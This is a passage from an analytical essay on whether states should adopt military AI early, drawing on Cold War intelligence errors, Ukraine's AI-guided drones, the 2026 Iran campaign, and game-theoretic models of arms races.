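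An error in one direction often led to an error in the other. Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap encouraged the low forecasts of the following decade. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* credits the argument over his articles with influencing policy for decades, and in the 1970s the estimates rose again. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes how some American projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. It had fewer than half that number, and Podvig found that the Americans had also seriously overestimated the missiles' capabilities. Likewise, officials who remembered missing Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 were determined not to miss another in 2002.

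### Why these cases can't give an error rate

The famous cases are a poor guide to how often suspicion is wrong, because they are famous mostly for serious mistakes. Their error rate would therefore be an unreliable starting estimate for a government with one report of a neighbour "investigating" AI weapons.

Suppose governments judge 100 suspected weapons programmes and are right about 90 of them. Historians write books about all ten mistakes and about five of the successes. Someone who reads all the books finds ten mistakes in fifteen cases and concludes that governments are wrong two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

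Some estimates were right, including one that few people remember because it did not lead to a war. In September 1964 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, announced that China might soon test a nuclear weapon, and China did so on 16 October. The Americans were still surprised that the bomb used uranium and not plutonium.

Some mistakes are also easier to find than others. The Iraq Survey Group could establish that Iraq had no stockpiles because an army had occupied the country. Nobody will count a secret programme as an underestimate if no defector ever describes it. The known cases therefore probably leave out some missed programmes, but nobody can say how many.

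The cases aren't independent. Two concern Iraq, and the memory of 1991 affected the 2002 estimate. Most are American, because the United States has published more of its old estimates than other countries. An agency with satellites and a large budget may make different mistakes from a small state that borders the rival.

Wohlstetter's study is better evidence about error rates than the famous cases, because he took every long-term forecast in a defined set of documents and didn't choose the embarrassing ones. Someone could do the same for AI weapons by collecting every official claim about a rival's programme, recording its date and the stage of activity claimed, and checking it years later. But many official claims about AI are too vague to check. A February 1962 forecast that the Soviet Union would have 350 to 650 ICBMs by mid-1967 could be compared with the actual number, 570, whereas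 a statement like "China is advancing rapidly in military AI" gives no number or date to check.

### How AI programmes differ

The Americans were good at counting Soviet launchers because launchers are large and slow to build. A satellite could photograph a silo while workers were digging it, and the silo took about eighteen months to finish. Submarine launchers took about two and a half years. McNamara warned Johnson that if the Soviet Union tried to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, the Americans might not see the programme until about three years before its deployment in significant force. Rivals would have much less warning of software that an army can install overnight.

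Multiple warheads posed the same kind of problem, because nobody could tell from a photograph of a silo how many warheads the missile inside carried. The 1979 SALT II treaty therefore counted every missile as carrying multiple warheads if its owner had tested that type with them. This is a precedent for treating a large drone fleet as autonomous once its owner has tested autonomous software on the same model. The rule would overcount, though, since Greece, for example, might have to count every Kargu drone that Turkey owns as autonomous, including those that crews steer by hand.

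Military AI programmes are harder to judge because they use civilian technology. Iraq's aluminium tubes were suspicious partly because few customers wanted tubes like them. The small computers in Russian drones are commercial products that factories, universities and hobbyists also buy, so a large order is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Biopreparat's laboratories could at least have aroused suspicion because of their size and their guards, but a team that trains image-recognition software can work in an ordinary office, and its members can truthfully say most of their work is civilian.

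Peierls's method may still be useful. If a country's best computer vision researchers stop publishing, stop attending conferences or take jobs at military institutes, its rivals have reason to investigate further. But many AI researchers have stopped publishing because their companies want to keep commercial secrets, so their silence is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than the silence of nuclear physicists would have been in 1942.

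Analysts of AI weapons today have a great advantage, because armies keep losing these weapons where the enemy can recover them. A Cold War case shows how much examining one machine can correct. The Soviet MiG-25 fighter had huge wings in photographs, and Western analysts feared that it was extremely manoeuvrable. In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected to Japan in one. American engineers took it apart and found a heavy aircraft, made largely of steel, that was fast in a straight line but not agile. The Americans had to wait years for that aircraft, but Ukrainian engineers now examine Russian drones all the time. They can notice within months that a new version no longer has a modem, for example, whereas it took a decade after the Sverdlovsk leak for a defector to reveal what the Soviet Union was doing.

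Captured drones are still a biased sample. Engineers get only those that crashed or were shot down, which may not include the newest software or any weapon the enemy is saving for another war. An analyst who assumes that a rival has only the weapons that have been recovered could underestimate it, the reverse of the missile gap mistake. Estonia can ask Ukraine for wreckage from the weapons that Russia would use against it, but nobody can give Taiwan the same kind of evidence about China's weapons.

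## What being first is worth and what waiting costs

Suppose the government with the hostile neighbour learns from a crashed drone exactly what the neighbour has fielded. It still has to judge how much it would suffer by getting the same weapon late. This delay loss depends on how long the government stays behind and how dangerous each month is. The government also has to estimate the harm that adopting early could do, since a state in a hurry may buy drones that don't work or shoot down its own pilots.

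### Why some weapons are harder to copy

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a lot of reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies were better at fighting with carriers. They had learned to launch large numbers of aircraft together against distant ships, while the British mostly used carriers to support their battleships. Having the first ship gave Britain no lasting lead, because the advantage came from reorganising the fleet around it.

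So buying a weapon late may be less dangerous than starting to reorganise late. A state that delays buying but has a trial unit work out tactics with a few prototypes could overtake a rival that has issued thousands of drones to units that still fight as they did before.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become much harder to imitate since the nineteenth century because they are more complex. Germany commissioned its first battleship of the new all-big-gun type in 1909, less than three years after Britain's HMS Dreadnought. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service more than eleven years after the American F-22, and the first J-20s had older engines, even though Chinese hackers had reportedly stolen American aircraft designs. Much of what makes a stealth fighter work is the experience its engineers gained by solving thousands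 of small problems while building it, which stolen designs don't include.

If they are right, some AI weapons should spread much faster than others. Anyone can buy the foam, plywood and chips for a drone like Russia's Molniya. Software that lets thousands of different drones share data and divide up targets is more like the stealth fighter, so the first state to get it working might stay ahead for years.

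Horowitz has since compared AI to electricity, saying "We don't talk about an electricity arms race" in a New York Times report that The Indian Express published. The comparison suggests that many states will get AI and that the gains will go to those that use it well. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories got most of their gains from electricity only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work around many small motors instead of one big steam engine.

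If military AI is like electric motors in factories, a one-year lead in buying software gives a state little advantage, but a decade's delay in changing how its headquarters work could put it at a serious disadvantage. The comparison fits decision-support systems better than weapons, because a factory that got electric motors first couldn't use them to quickly destroy its competitors.

### What automatic guidance adds

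The clearest evidence of what an army loses by being behind comes from Ukraine's use of drones that can finish an attack on their own after a person has picked the target. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, this guidance raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Ukrainian units can then often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

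The researchers relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance. They did not run a trial, and the best crews may have got the new drones first, so some of the improvement may be due to the crews. The Ukrainians also counted a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. The CSIS paper calls the gain three- to fourfold, but that is true only if crews were already succeeding 20% of the time. Starting from 10%, it would be seven- or eightfold.

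Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a better test, which the Ukrainian defence ministry published in September 2026. Each of seven companies had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven passed, which required at least two hits.

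At least six companies would pass about 70% of the time if each drone had a 75% chance of hitting, and about 6% of the time if the chance was 50%. The result therefore fits the high figures from the interviews. But the published scenario includes no enemy jamming or gunfire, and the ministry did not test piloted drones for comparison. The ministry also says that hits with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but that could be just because Ukraine has many more of these drones.

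Some claims about the effect of AI guidance are too large. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine hoped to give AI guidance to half the drones it bought that year, about a million, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If guidance makes a drone hit four times as often, giving it to one million of two million drones would multiply total hits by two and a half, and giving it to all of them would only quadruple hits.

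An army whose drones lack guidance can partly make up for it with numbers. To hit 600 vehicles a month, it needs about 800 drones if 75% hit and about 4,000 if 15% do. Ukraine pays $500 to $1,000 for a drone, according to Siegel, in *Pentagon Revvs Up Drone Attack Mission*, so the extra 3,200 drones would cost at most $3.2 million a month. Even a small state could afford that. Finding enough pilots for five times as many flights would be harder, and Ukraine is short of soldiers.

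Some drones avoid jamming without automatic guidance because a fibre-optic cable, rather than a radio signal, carries the pilot's commands. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. In an American contest for attack drones, a fibre-optic model of Ukrainian design came first with 99.3 points out of 100, more than 11 ahead of the next, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). The military operators had trained on each system for only two hours.

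The cable on that drone is at most 20 kilometres long and can snag or break, so AI guidance is more useful at longer ranges. The Hornet drone has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes, a publisher of military reference works, that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations credits precise drones in large numbers with helping to reverse Russia's gains of 2025. That is evidence for the value of cheap, precise drones in general, and AI is only one way to make them precise.

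### How fast rivals catch up

Each side in Ukraine can copy the other's drone hardware "in a matter of weeks", according to CSIS. Software takes longer to copy because Ukrainian companies encrypt it, so an engineer who recovers the chip can't easily read it. But they build much of their software on free programs, and Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs one too, so a rival can often build something similar without stealing anything.

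Training data for AI drones is hard to get in peacetime. Ukrainian drones can now recognize a target in combat from about 1 kilometre on average, up from 300 metres, and the companies improve their software with footage from the front. A country at peace has no such footage of its own, although an ally might share it. The advantage the footage gives fades quickly, because soldiers change their camouflage and tactics and the software then needs new examples. A state that fielded AI drones in 2026 and didn't fight until 2030 would go to war with old data.

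Ukrainian soldiers learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas they used to need many hours of flying. Such short training makes it easier for a state that buys late to catch up, though learning to fly one drone is much simpler than learning to coordinate thousands.

Neither side in the Ukraine war has kept an important lead in AI drones for long. By about 2024, both were using drones that flew the final approach automatically. Russia seems to have started using the V2U, which probably picks its own targets, in February 2025. By the summer of 2026, Ukraine was launching thousands of Hornets, whose tracking system, according to Janes, can detect and attack targets autonomously. If Janes is right, Ukraine needed at most about sixteen months to get something comparable. Russia did not win the war in those months, but it may have had too few V2Us to make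 a difference.

Defences catch up as well. Ukraine's FP-1, a long-range attack drone, seems to have surprised Russian air defences when it appeared in late 2024. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that its effectiveness then went through "a long and steep decline" before showing signs of recovery in 2026, though the evidence of recovery comes from Fire Point, the drone's manufacturer. A first mover therefore has to keep improving its weapon to keep its initial advantage.

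Countries that aren't fighting for survival copy weapons much more slowly. Russia began launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022. The United States first used its own one-way attack drone, a reverse-engineered Shahed called LUCAS, in combat against Iran in 2026. The most powerful armed forces in the world took about three and a half years to copy a fairly simple weapon that was in the news almost every week.

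The Pentagon announced a $1.1 billion programme to buy cheap attack drones in December 2025. By June 2026, Tech Times reports, it had ordered 20,000 and companies had shipped about 3,000, of which 2,400 came from one company. Edwards (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*, says the Pentagon had bought the 30,000 it originally planned. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of about 500,000 that the Pentagon's Emil Michael claimed five months later, unless he was counting many other kinds of drone.

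The slow American start still had one benefit. The winning design in the Pentagon's contest came from a Ukrainian manufacturer, so the United States could order a drone developed during a war, after Ukraine had paid for the earlier designs that failed.

The threshold for adopting depends heavily on how long catching up takes. Suppose the L of 75 in the worked example represents three years of catching up, with the same danger every month. If the government could catch up in three months, as armies at war sometimes do, L would fall to about 6 and the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.8.

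But the danger probably isn't the same every month. A neighbour that knows its lead will last three months can attack in the second month. Ukraine could adapt over several years because it survived the first weeks of the invasion. Estonia might not survive long enough to do the same, so it can't use Ukraine's copying times to estimate its own delay loss.

### AI in the war with Iran

The largest known test of a decision-support system in war is Operation Epic Fury, in which the United States bombed Iran for 38 days from 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that American forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets, according to Breaking Defense. That is about 340 a day. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that they hit 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of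 Central Command, described the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI, because planners can prepare the targets for the first day of a war months in advance. The best evidence of a gain predates the war. According to CSET, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A count of targets measures effort, not whether the strikes achieved what the United States wanted, and the Pentagon hasn't published a comparison with a campaign planned without Maven.

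Speed leaves less time for checking. If 20 people each work twelve hours to process 1,000 targets in a day, one person can spend about 14 minutes on each target. With 2,000 people, two could spend the whole day on each target. Central Command had far more than 20 people working on Iran, but the software is meant to reduce the number of people needed per target. Cooper says that humans always make the final decision to shoot, but that is less reassuring if they have only a few minutes to make it.

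On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, next to a military compound. Iranian officials said 175 people were killed in Minab that day, most of them students. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault, and the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school was easy to find because it had a website, which Reuters found contained dozens of photographs of the children (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, The Business Standard).

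The evidence so far doesn't support early reports that blamed AI for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Anthropic's Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school, and that analysts blame old data and the targeting process. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to check the outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own targeting software, so if these sources are right, the software worked and officers overrode it.

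Adopting AI for speed can increase the number of mistaken strikes even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in a thousand is wrong, a campaign against 500 targets will probably include no mistakes, but one against 13,000 will include about 13. An army that uses AI to strike more targets needs to cut its error rate in proportion to avoid killing more civilians than before. It could also use the time that Maven saves to check each target more carefully, which would be a reason to adopt the software.

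Ferguson draws a different lesson from the war. He says the United States should have won but lost because it had too few AI-guided drones and defences against drones. He thinks that with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, it could have destroyed far more of Iran's drones and mobile launchers and possibly kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

Ferguson is right that the United States was short of cheap drones, though it did have some. It used LUCAS drones in the war, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that in November the Pentagon said it had sent Central Command more than 1,300 attack drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems during the year. But 1,300 drones is a tiny fraction of the number Ferguson has in mind, and some of these systems may have arrived after the bombing stopped.

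His claim that this shortage lost the war is much weaker. We can't know whether more drones would have changed the outcome, and whether the United States lost depends on what it was trying to achieve. Iran's advantage was its large stock of cheap drones and missiles, not a lead in AI, so the war is better evidence of the harm from neglecting mass production and interceptors than of the harm from falling behind in military AI.

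### Early starts that disappointed

Russia tested the Uran-9, an armed ground vehicle, in Syria in 2018. It lost its signal and missed targets, according to The Indian Express. Russian military researchers later reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for about a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. It had to stay within a few hundred metres of its operators, though its designers had expected a range of several kilometres, and it couldn't shoot accurately while moving.

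The Uran-9 was remotely controlled, so it was more an early attempt at robotic warfare than at military AI. Still, Russia sent such a vehicle to a war years before most armies and gained little from it. When Russia invaded Ukraine four years later, the machines that changed the fighting were small, cheap and airborne. A trial of a few vehicles is at least an inexpensive way to learn that a design doesn't work. Russia would have lost much more if it had equipped whole brigades with the Uran-9 before testing it.

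The American Replicator programme shows that a state can decide to move early and still field its systems late. It aimed to keep pace with China (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*), but it had delivered only hundreds of drones when its deadline for thousands passed in August 2025.

Accounts differ on how badly Replicator failed. The Pentagon unit in charge was still reporting in August 2025 that the programme was on track, according to the Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?*. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first part of the programme, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and that "thousands more on contract" were still coming off the assembly line when he left, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether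 most of the drones were late or never came.

The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, found that some systems were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and that others were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to get software that could command large numbers of different drones at once. From Gilli and Gilli's argument, one would expect this software to be the hardest part. A state can buy more drones, but this kind of software is harder to speed up with money.

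The Pentagon paid for the attempt without getting the lead it wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), it secured $200 million for Replicator in the 2024 budget and asked for $500 million the next year, while some observers worried that the money would be taken from missiles for the Pacific. Advocates of moving early could plausibly argue that American companies learned to build drones faster through the programme, but the companies would have learned much the same from a hedge, without a promise to field thousands of drones by a fixed date.

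### Accidents and unreliable software

Two instructive accidents with autonomous weapons happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April they destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

In the first case, the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad and that training had not prepared the crew to spot false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less contact with other units than it should have had.

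The US Army had fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, so these deaths are evidence of what can go wrong with a mature automatic weapon, even one with simple targets such as missiles. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions near some 60 Patriot units. With that many flights, even a very unlikely error was likely to happen at some point. A state that issues thousands of newer weapons, with software that changes every few weeks, should expect more accidents than this.

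The risk from software was also central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to control them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

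The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and it said it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued, according to DefenseScoop. At the time, American forces were reportedly using Claude along with Maven in the Iran campaign.

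The Pentagon's answer is about who should decide how the armed forces fight, and an elected government does have a better claim to that decision than a company. But it doesn't address Amodei's point about reliability. A seller who says its product isn't good enough for a customer's purpose is usually more believable than one who says it is, particularly when the admission may lose it a large contract. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, though, so its word shouldn't replace testing.

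Amodei was talking about large general-purpose models. The guidance in Ukrainian drones uses small models that companies train on limited sets of images to recognize things like armoured vehicles, and the ministry's trial tested them on that task. How well the small models work doesn't show whether a model like Claude could safely run a weapon, or vice versa, so a government has to test each kind separately. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their release, which would leave his testers very little time to find out whether Amodei is right.

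## Whether adoption deters rivals or spurs them on

A state that fields AI weapons can become less safe even if the weapons work perfectly, because its neighbour may respond by fielding some too. Or the neighbour may drop its plans because it concludes that it would now lose a war. The provocation effect, E, is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

### Deterrence and the spiral

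In a 1976 book on how governments misjudge each other, the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two accounts of how states react to a rival's weapons. In the deterrence account, an aggressive state looks for opponents that seem weak or irresolute, so a peaceful state that doesn't arm invites an attack. In the spiral account, neither state wants a war, but each thinks the other is arming to start one and arms in response. In *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, Arlt (2018) notes that people who believe in the spiral often cite the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, while believers in deterrence cite the Cold War.

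The accounts support opposite policies, and the neighbour's behaviour may not show which is right. A neighbour that answers new drones with its own could be an aggressor that the drones failed to deter or a frightened state that feels it has no choice. Jervis thought the right account depended mostly on what the other side wants.

Suppose adopting does 40 units of harm if the neighbour is frightened, but prevents 30 if the neighbour is an opportunist that would field the weapon only against an unarmed victim. E is then zero if there is a 43% chance that the neighbour is frightened, and 15, as in the worked example, if the chance is 64%. A government that doesn't know its neighbour's motives may therefore not know whether E is positive or negative.

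A record of invasions makes it more likely that the neighbour is an opportunist. It therefore lowers E as well as raising the delay loss, and both changes favour adopting. But frightened states attack too. Jervis argued that war broke out in 1914 because each continental power believed that striking first would bring a major advantage, so even a country content with the status quo felt great pressure to attack.

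### Telling defensive weapons from offensive ones

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the danger of a spiral depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attacking is easier than defending. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and the two kinds of weapon look alike, because a peaceful state then has to arm just as an aggressor would. If defence is easier and the weapons look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

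The mixed cases are less dangerous than the worst one. If attack is easier but offensive and defensive weapons look different, other states can spot an aggressor by what it buys. If defence is easier but the weapons look alike, states may still alarm each other, but each can be safe without matching everything the other has.

Some military AI, such as jammers and automatic guns that shoot at missiles, is easy to recognize as defensive because it can't capture a town. Attack drones are harder to classify, because the same Molniya drone can stop an invading column or support one. The 20-kilometre cable on a fibre-optic drone limits how far it can fly from its crew, but an invading army brings its crews along. It also matters where drones are based. Drones on Taiwan that can sink landing ships don't enable Taiwan to invade China, whereas similar drones on American ships could help to blockade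 Chinese ports.

Software makes defensive weapons even harder to tell apart from offensive ones. An interceptor drone already flies and carries explosives, so its owner might be able to make it attack trucks by installing a program that recognizes them. Budgets don't make the distinction much clearer either. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology together, and a Chinese analyst can't tell from that total how much of the money is for defence.

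Whether AI weapons favour attack or defence is also unclear. In Ukraine, small drones have made it hard for either army to advance, which suggests that they help the defender. But Operation Spiderweb showed how much damage cheap drones can do to bombers on the ground in a surprise attack, which suggests that they help the attacker. The Russian news agency Interfax, citing the Associated Press, reported that American forces used hundreds of interceptors against Iranian missiles and drones. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed drone perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, so a defender who relies on Patriots can run out of money or missiles long before the attacker runs out of drones. Cheap AI-guided interceptors could change that, and they also frighten a neighbour less than attack drones do.

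### How a small risk of aggression can start a race

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier becomes a stag hunt if each government scores 4 when neither has the weapon and 3 when it alone has it, while the other scores stay at 2 if both have it and 1 if only the neighbour does. Jervis used the stag hunt in 1978 to describe the security dilemma. The best outcome for each government is now that neither arms, but each would still rather arm than be the only one without the weapon. With these scores, a government should arm only if it thinks its neighbour is more than 50% likely to arm.

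*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how two sensible governments in a stag hunt can end up in an arms race they should be able to avoid. In its model, two governments decide at the same time whether to arm. Each knows how much it wants the weapon but not how much the other does, and there is a very small chance that the other is so aggressive that it will arm whatever happens.

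That small chance can grow. Suppose that 1% of governments would arm in any case and others are almost as keen. A government that scores 3.9 rather than 3 for being the only one armed should arm once the chance that its neighbour will do so passes 9%, and even keener governments should arm at 1%. If another 4% of governments would arm at 1%, the chance that the neighbour arms is 5%, which is enough to persuade the next keenest group, and so on.

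Arming spreads to every government if, at each step, the share willing to arm is larger than the perceived chance that a rival will arm. Otherwise it stops. For example, if 15% of governments have decided to arm and the rest would do so only if they saw at least a 20% chance that a rival would, the share stays at 15%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race can be certain even when the share of truly aggressive governments is close to zero, but only if governments are unsure enough about how much their rivals value the weapon.

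Talks can stop this spread even though either side can lie. A simple example has three kinds of government. A very tough one always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure that the other will. A fairly tough one wants to do whatever the other does, so it cares most about learning the other's choice. Before deciding whether to arm, each can call itself a dove or a hawk.

The very tough and the normal governments both call themselves doves because that makes the other side least likely to arm. The fairly tough government calls itself a hawk, which makes the other side more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about what that side will do. A government that hears "dove" therefore knows it faces either a normal or a very tough government. If very tough governments are rare, it can safely stay unarmed, and the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero.

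Talks don't always work. If striking first brings a large advantage, the two sides are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, where what they tell each other makes no difference. Talks also can't fix a faulty warning system, so they would not prevent the false alarms that threaten the deployment condition. A government needs better intelligence for that.

The model is also least reassuring about belligerent neighbours, because it assumes that very tough governments are rare. A government whose neighbour has invaded other countries can't put the chance of facing one at 1%. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of both outcomes. In 1935 Britain agreed with Germany to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one, and Hitler signed without intending to keep his word. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, and both may have been sincere.

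States can slow an arms race through negotiation, restraint by one side, or tacit bargaining, in which each side adjusts to what the other does. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (2011) compare the three in *Arms Races and Cooperation* and examine how deliberate deception, poor intelligence and misinterpretation complicate them. The deployment condition combines restraint with tacit bargaining, so deception and poor intelligence are problems for it too.

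In Baliga and Sjöström's model nobody can wait for evidence, because both sides have to decide at once. A hedge can make waiting worthwhile, because a government that can field the weapon quickly loses less if only its rival has it. Suppose the hedge raises the score for being the only one without the weapon from 1 to 1.8. A keen government that would have armed at a 9% chance of its rival arming should now wait until that chance reaches 33%. If enough governments have hedges, arming stops spreading before it reaches most of them. This is a good argument for the deployment condition, provided that states prepare while they wait and that their preparations don't look like arming.

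### When one side can outspend the other

Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models the deterrence account. In the model, two states have conflicting interests, and at least one is unsure whether the other can bear the strain of higher military spending. This uncertainty causes arms races.

A build-up can show a poorer rival that the richer state can keep spending, and the rival may then give way rather than ruin itself in a race it will lose. Admirers of Ronald Reagan often describe the end of the Cold War this way. Kydd's model also supports the common complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most.

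Kydd's argument supports going first only for the side that can win the race. The United States is richer than China, but Ferguson thinks China dominates drone manufacturing, so the United States might be the side that can't keep up in a race to build cheap drones. A small country with a larger, belligerent neighbour is in a worse position. If it starts a race, it may end up conceding more than if it had spent the money on interceptors.

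The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that a state expecting to be much weaker in a few years may choose to fight now, because the stronger side can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later. A richer state's build-up could therefore provoke an attack before it is finished, even if the completed build-up would make its rival give way. A hedge that lets the richer state field the weapons faster would also shorten this dangerous period.

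### Does knowing more about a rival help?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a case where knowing more about a rival makes things worse. People who demand evidence before adopting military AI assume that such knowledge leads to better decisions.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each choosing how careful to be. A team's performance is its skill minus its caution. The best-performing team wins, and the less cautious it was, the higher the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. A team that doesn't know anyone's skill, including its own, has less reason to take risks. A team that learns it is slightly behind can overtake the leader by being a little less careful, and the leader, who can see this, becomes less careful too. The danger was highest when every team knew every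 team's skill, and hostility between the teams also tended to raise it.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more optimistic result with a similar model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. If rivals learn that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to race and the leader can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both take less care. In their model, the first effect usually outweighs the second because close races are less common. Races are also more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

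Both models describe a race to a single decisive technology, which fits superintelligence better than it fits drones. They also assume that teams without information still know how skilled rivals usually are, which real governments often don't. American intelligence agencies knew little about Soviet missiles during the missile-gap scare, and this didn't reassure the United States.

The models still help a government that wants evidence first, because they separate a rival's deployment of a weapon from its progress in developing one. To apply the deployment condition, the government needs to know whether the neighbour has issued the weapon to its troops, not whose engineers are ahead. News that the engineers are almost level is the kind most likely to make a government skip tests. A government avoids much of the danger that Armstrong and his colleagues describe if it chooses its testing standards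 before the intelligence arrives and doesn't let officials waive them because a race is close. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board was set up to do roughly the opposite, by making requirements easier to waive.

### From a parade in Beijing to a factory in Ohio

The events after China's parade of September 2025 look like a spiral. After seeing drones there that were built to fly alongside fighter jets, Pentagon officials judged their own programme to be behind. In March 2026 Anduril started making similar drones at a new factory outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official told the New York Times, in a report published by The Indian Express, that this was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

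To learn whether the parade caused the build-up, we have to ask what the United States would have done without it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied war, separated the two parts of the answer in an equation, which Arlt reviews. If x is the number of weapons a state has and y the number its rival has, then x grows at the rate

ky − ax + g

Here k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's weapons, and a measures how much the burden of its own weapons slows it down. The last term, g, is Richardson's "grievance", which covers whatever a state would build for reasons of its own. If reactions outweigh burdens on both sides, the arms race escalates without limit. Harold Brown thought that the Soviet Union kept building weapons regardless of what the Americans did, which amounts to claiming that its k was close to zero.

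American plans for these drones were well advanced before the parade. The US Air Force said in 2023 that it was planning for about 1,000 of them, and in April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first models. Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, and the General Atomics prototype first flew in August 2025, a week before the parade. So the United States would almost certainly have made the drones anyway. The parade can explain at most the three months, and some of that may be due to a company wanting to impress its customer.

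The formula from the worked calculation is too simple for this case because E counts only rivals that would otherwise have held back. If p(a) is the harm from speeding up a rival that would have fielded the weapon anyway, the threshold becomes (C + E) / (L + C + E − p(a)). With the earlier numbers and a harm of 5, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.26. Speeding up a rival by a few months therefore hardly affects the decision, but pushing a reluctant rival into fielding the weapon can reverse it.

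The parade may also have been a response to the Americans. In 2021 a Chinese company showed a drone, the FH-97, that closely resembled the American Valkyrie, which had first flown two years earlier. Each side can therefore say that the other moved first. The Pentagon also had other ways to learn about Chinese drones. The officials who spoke to the New York Times said that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factories, displays and weapons deals.

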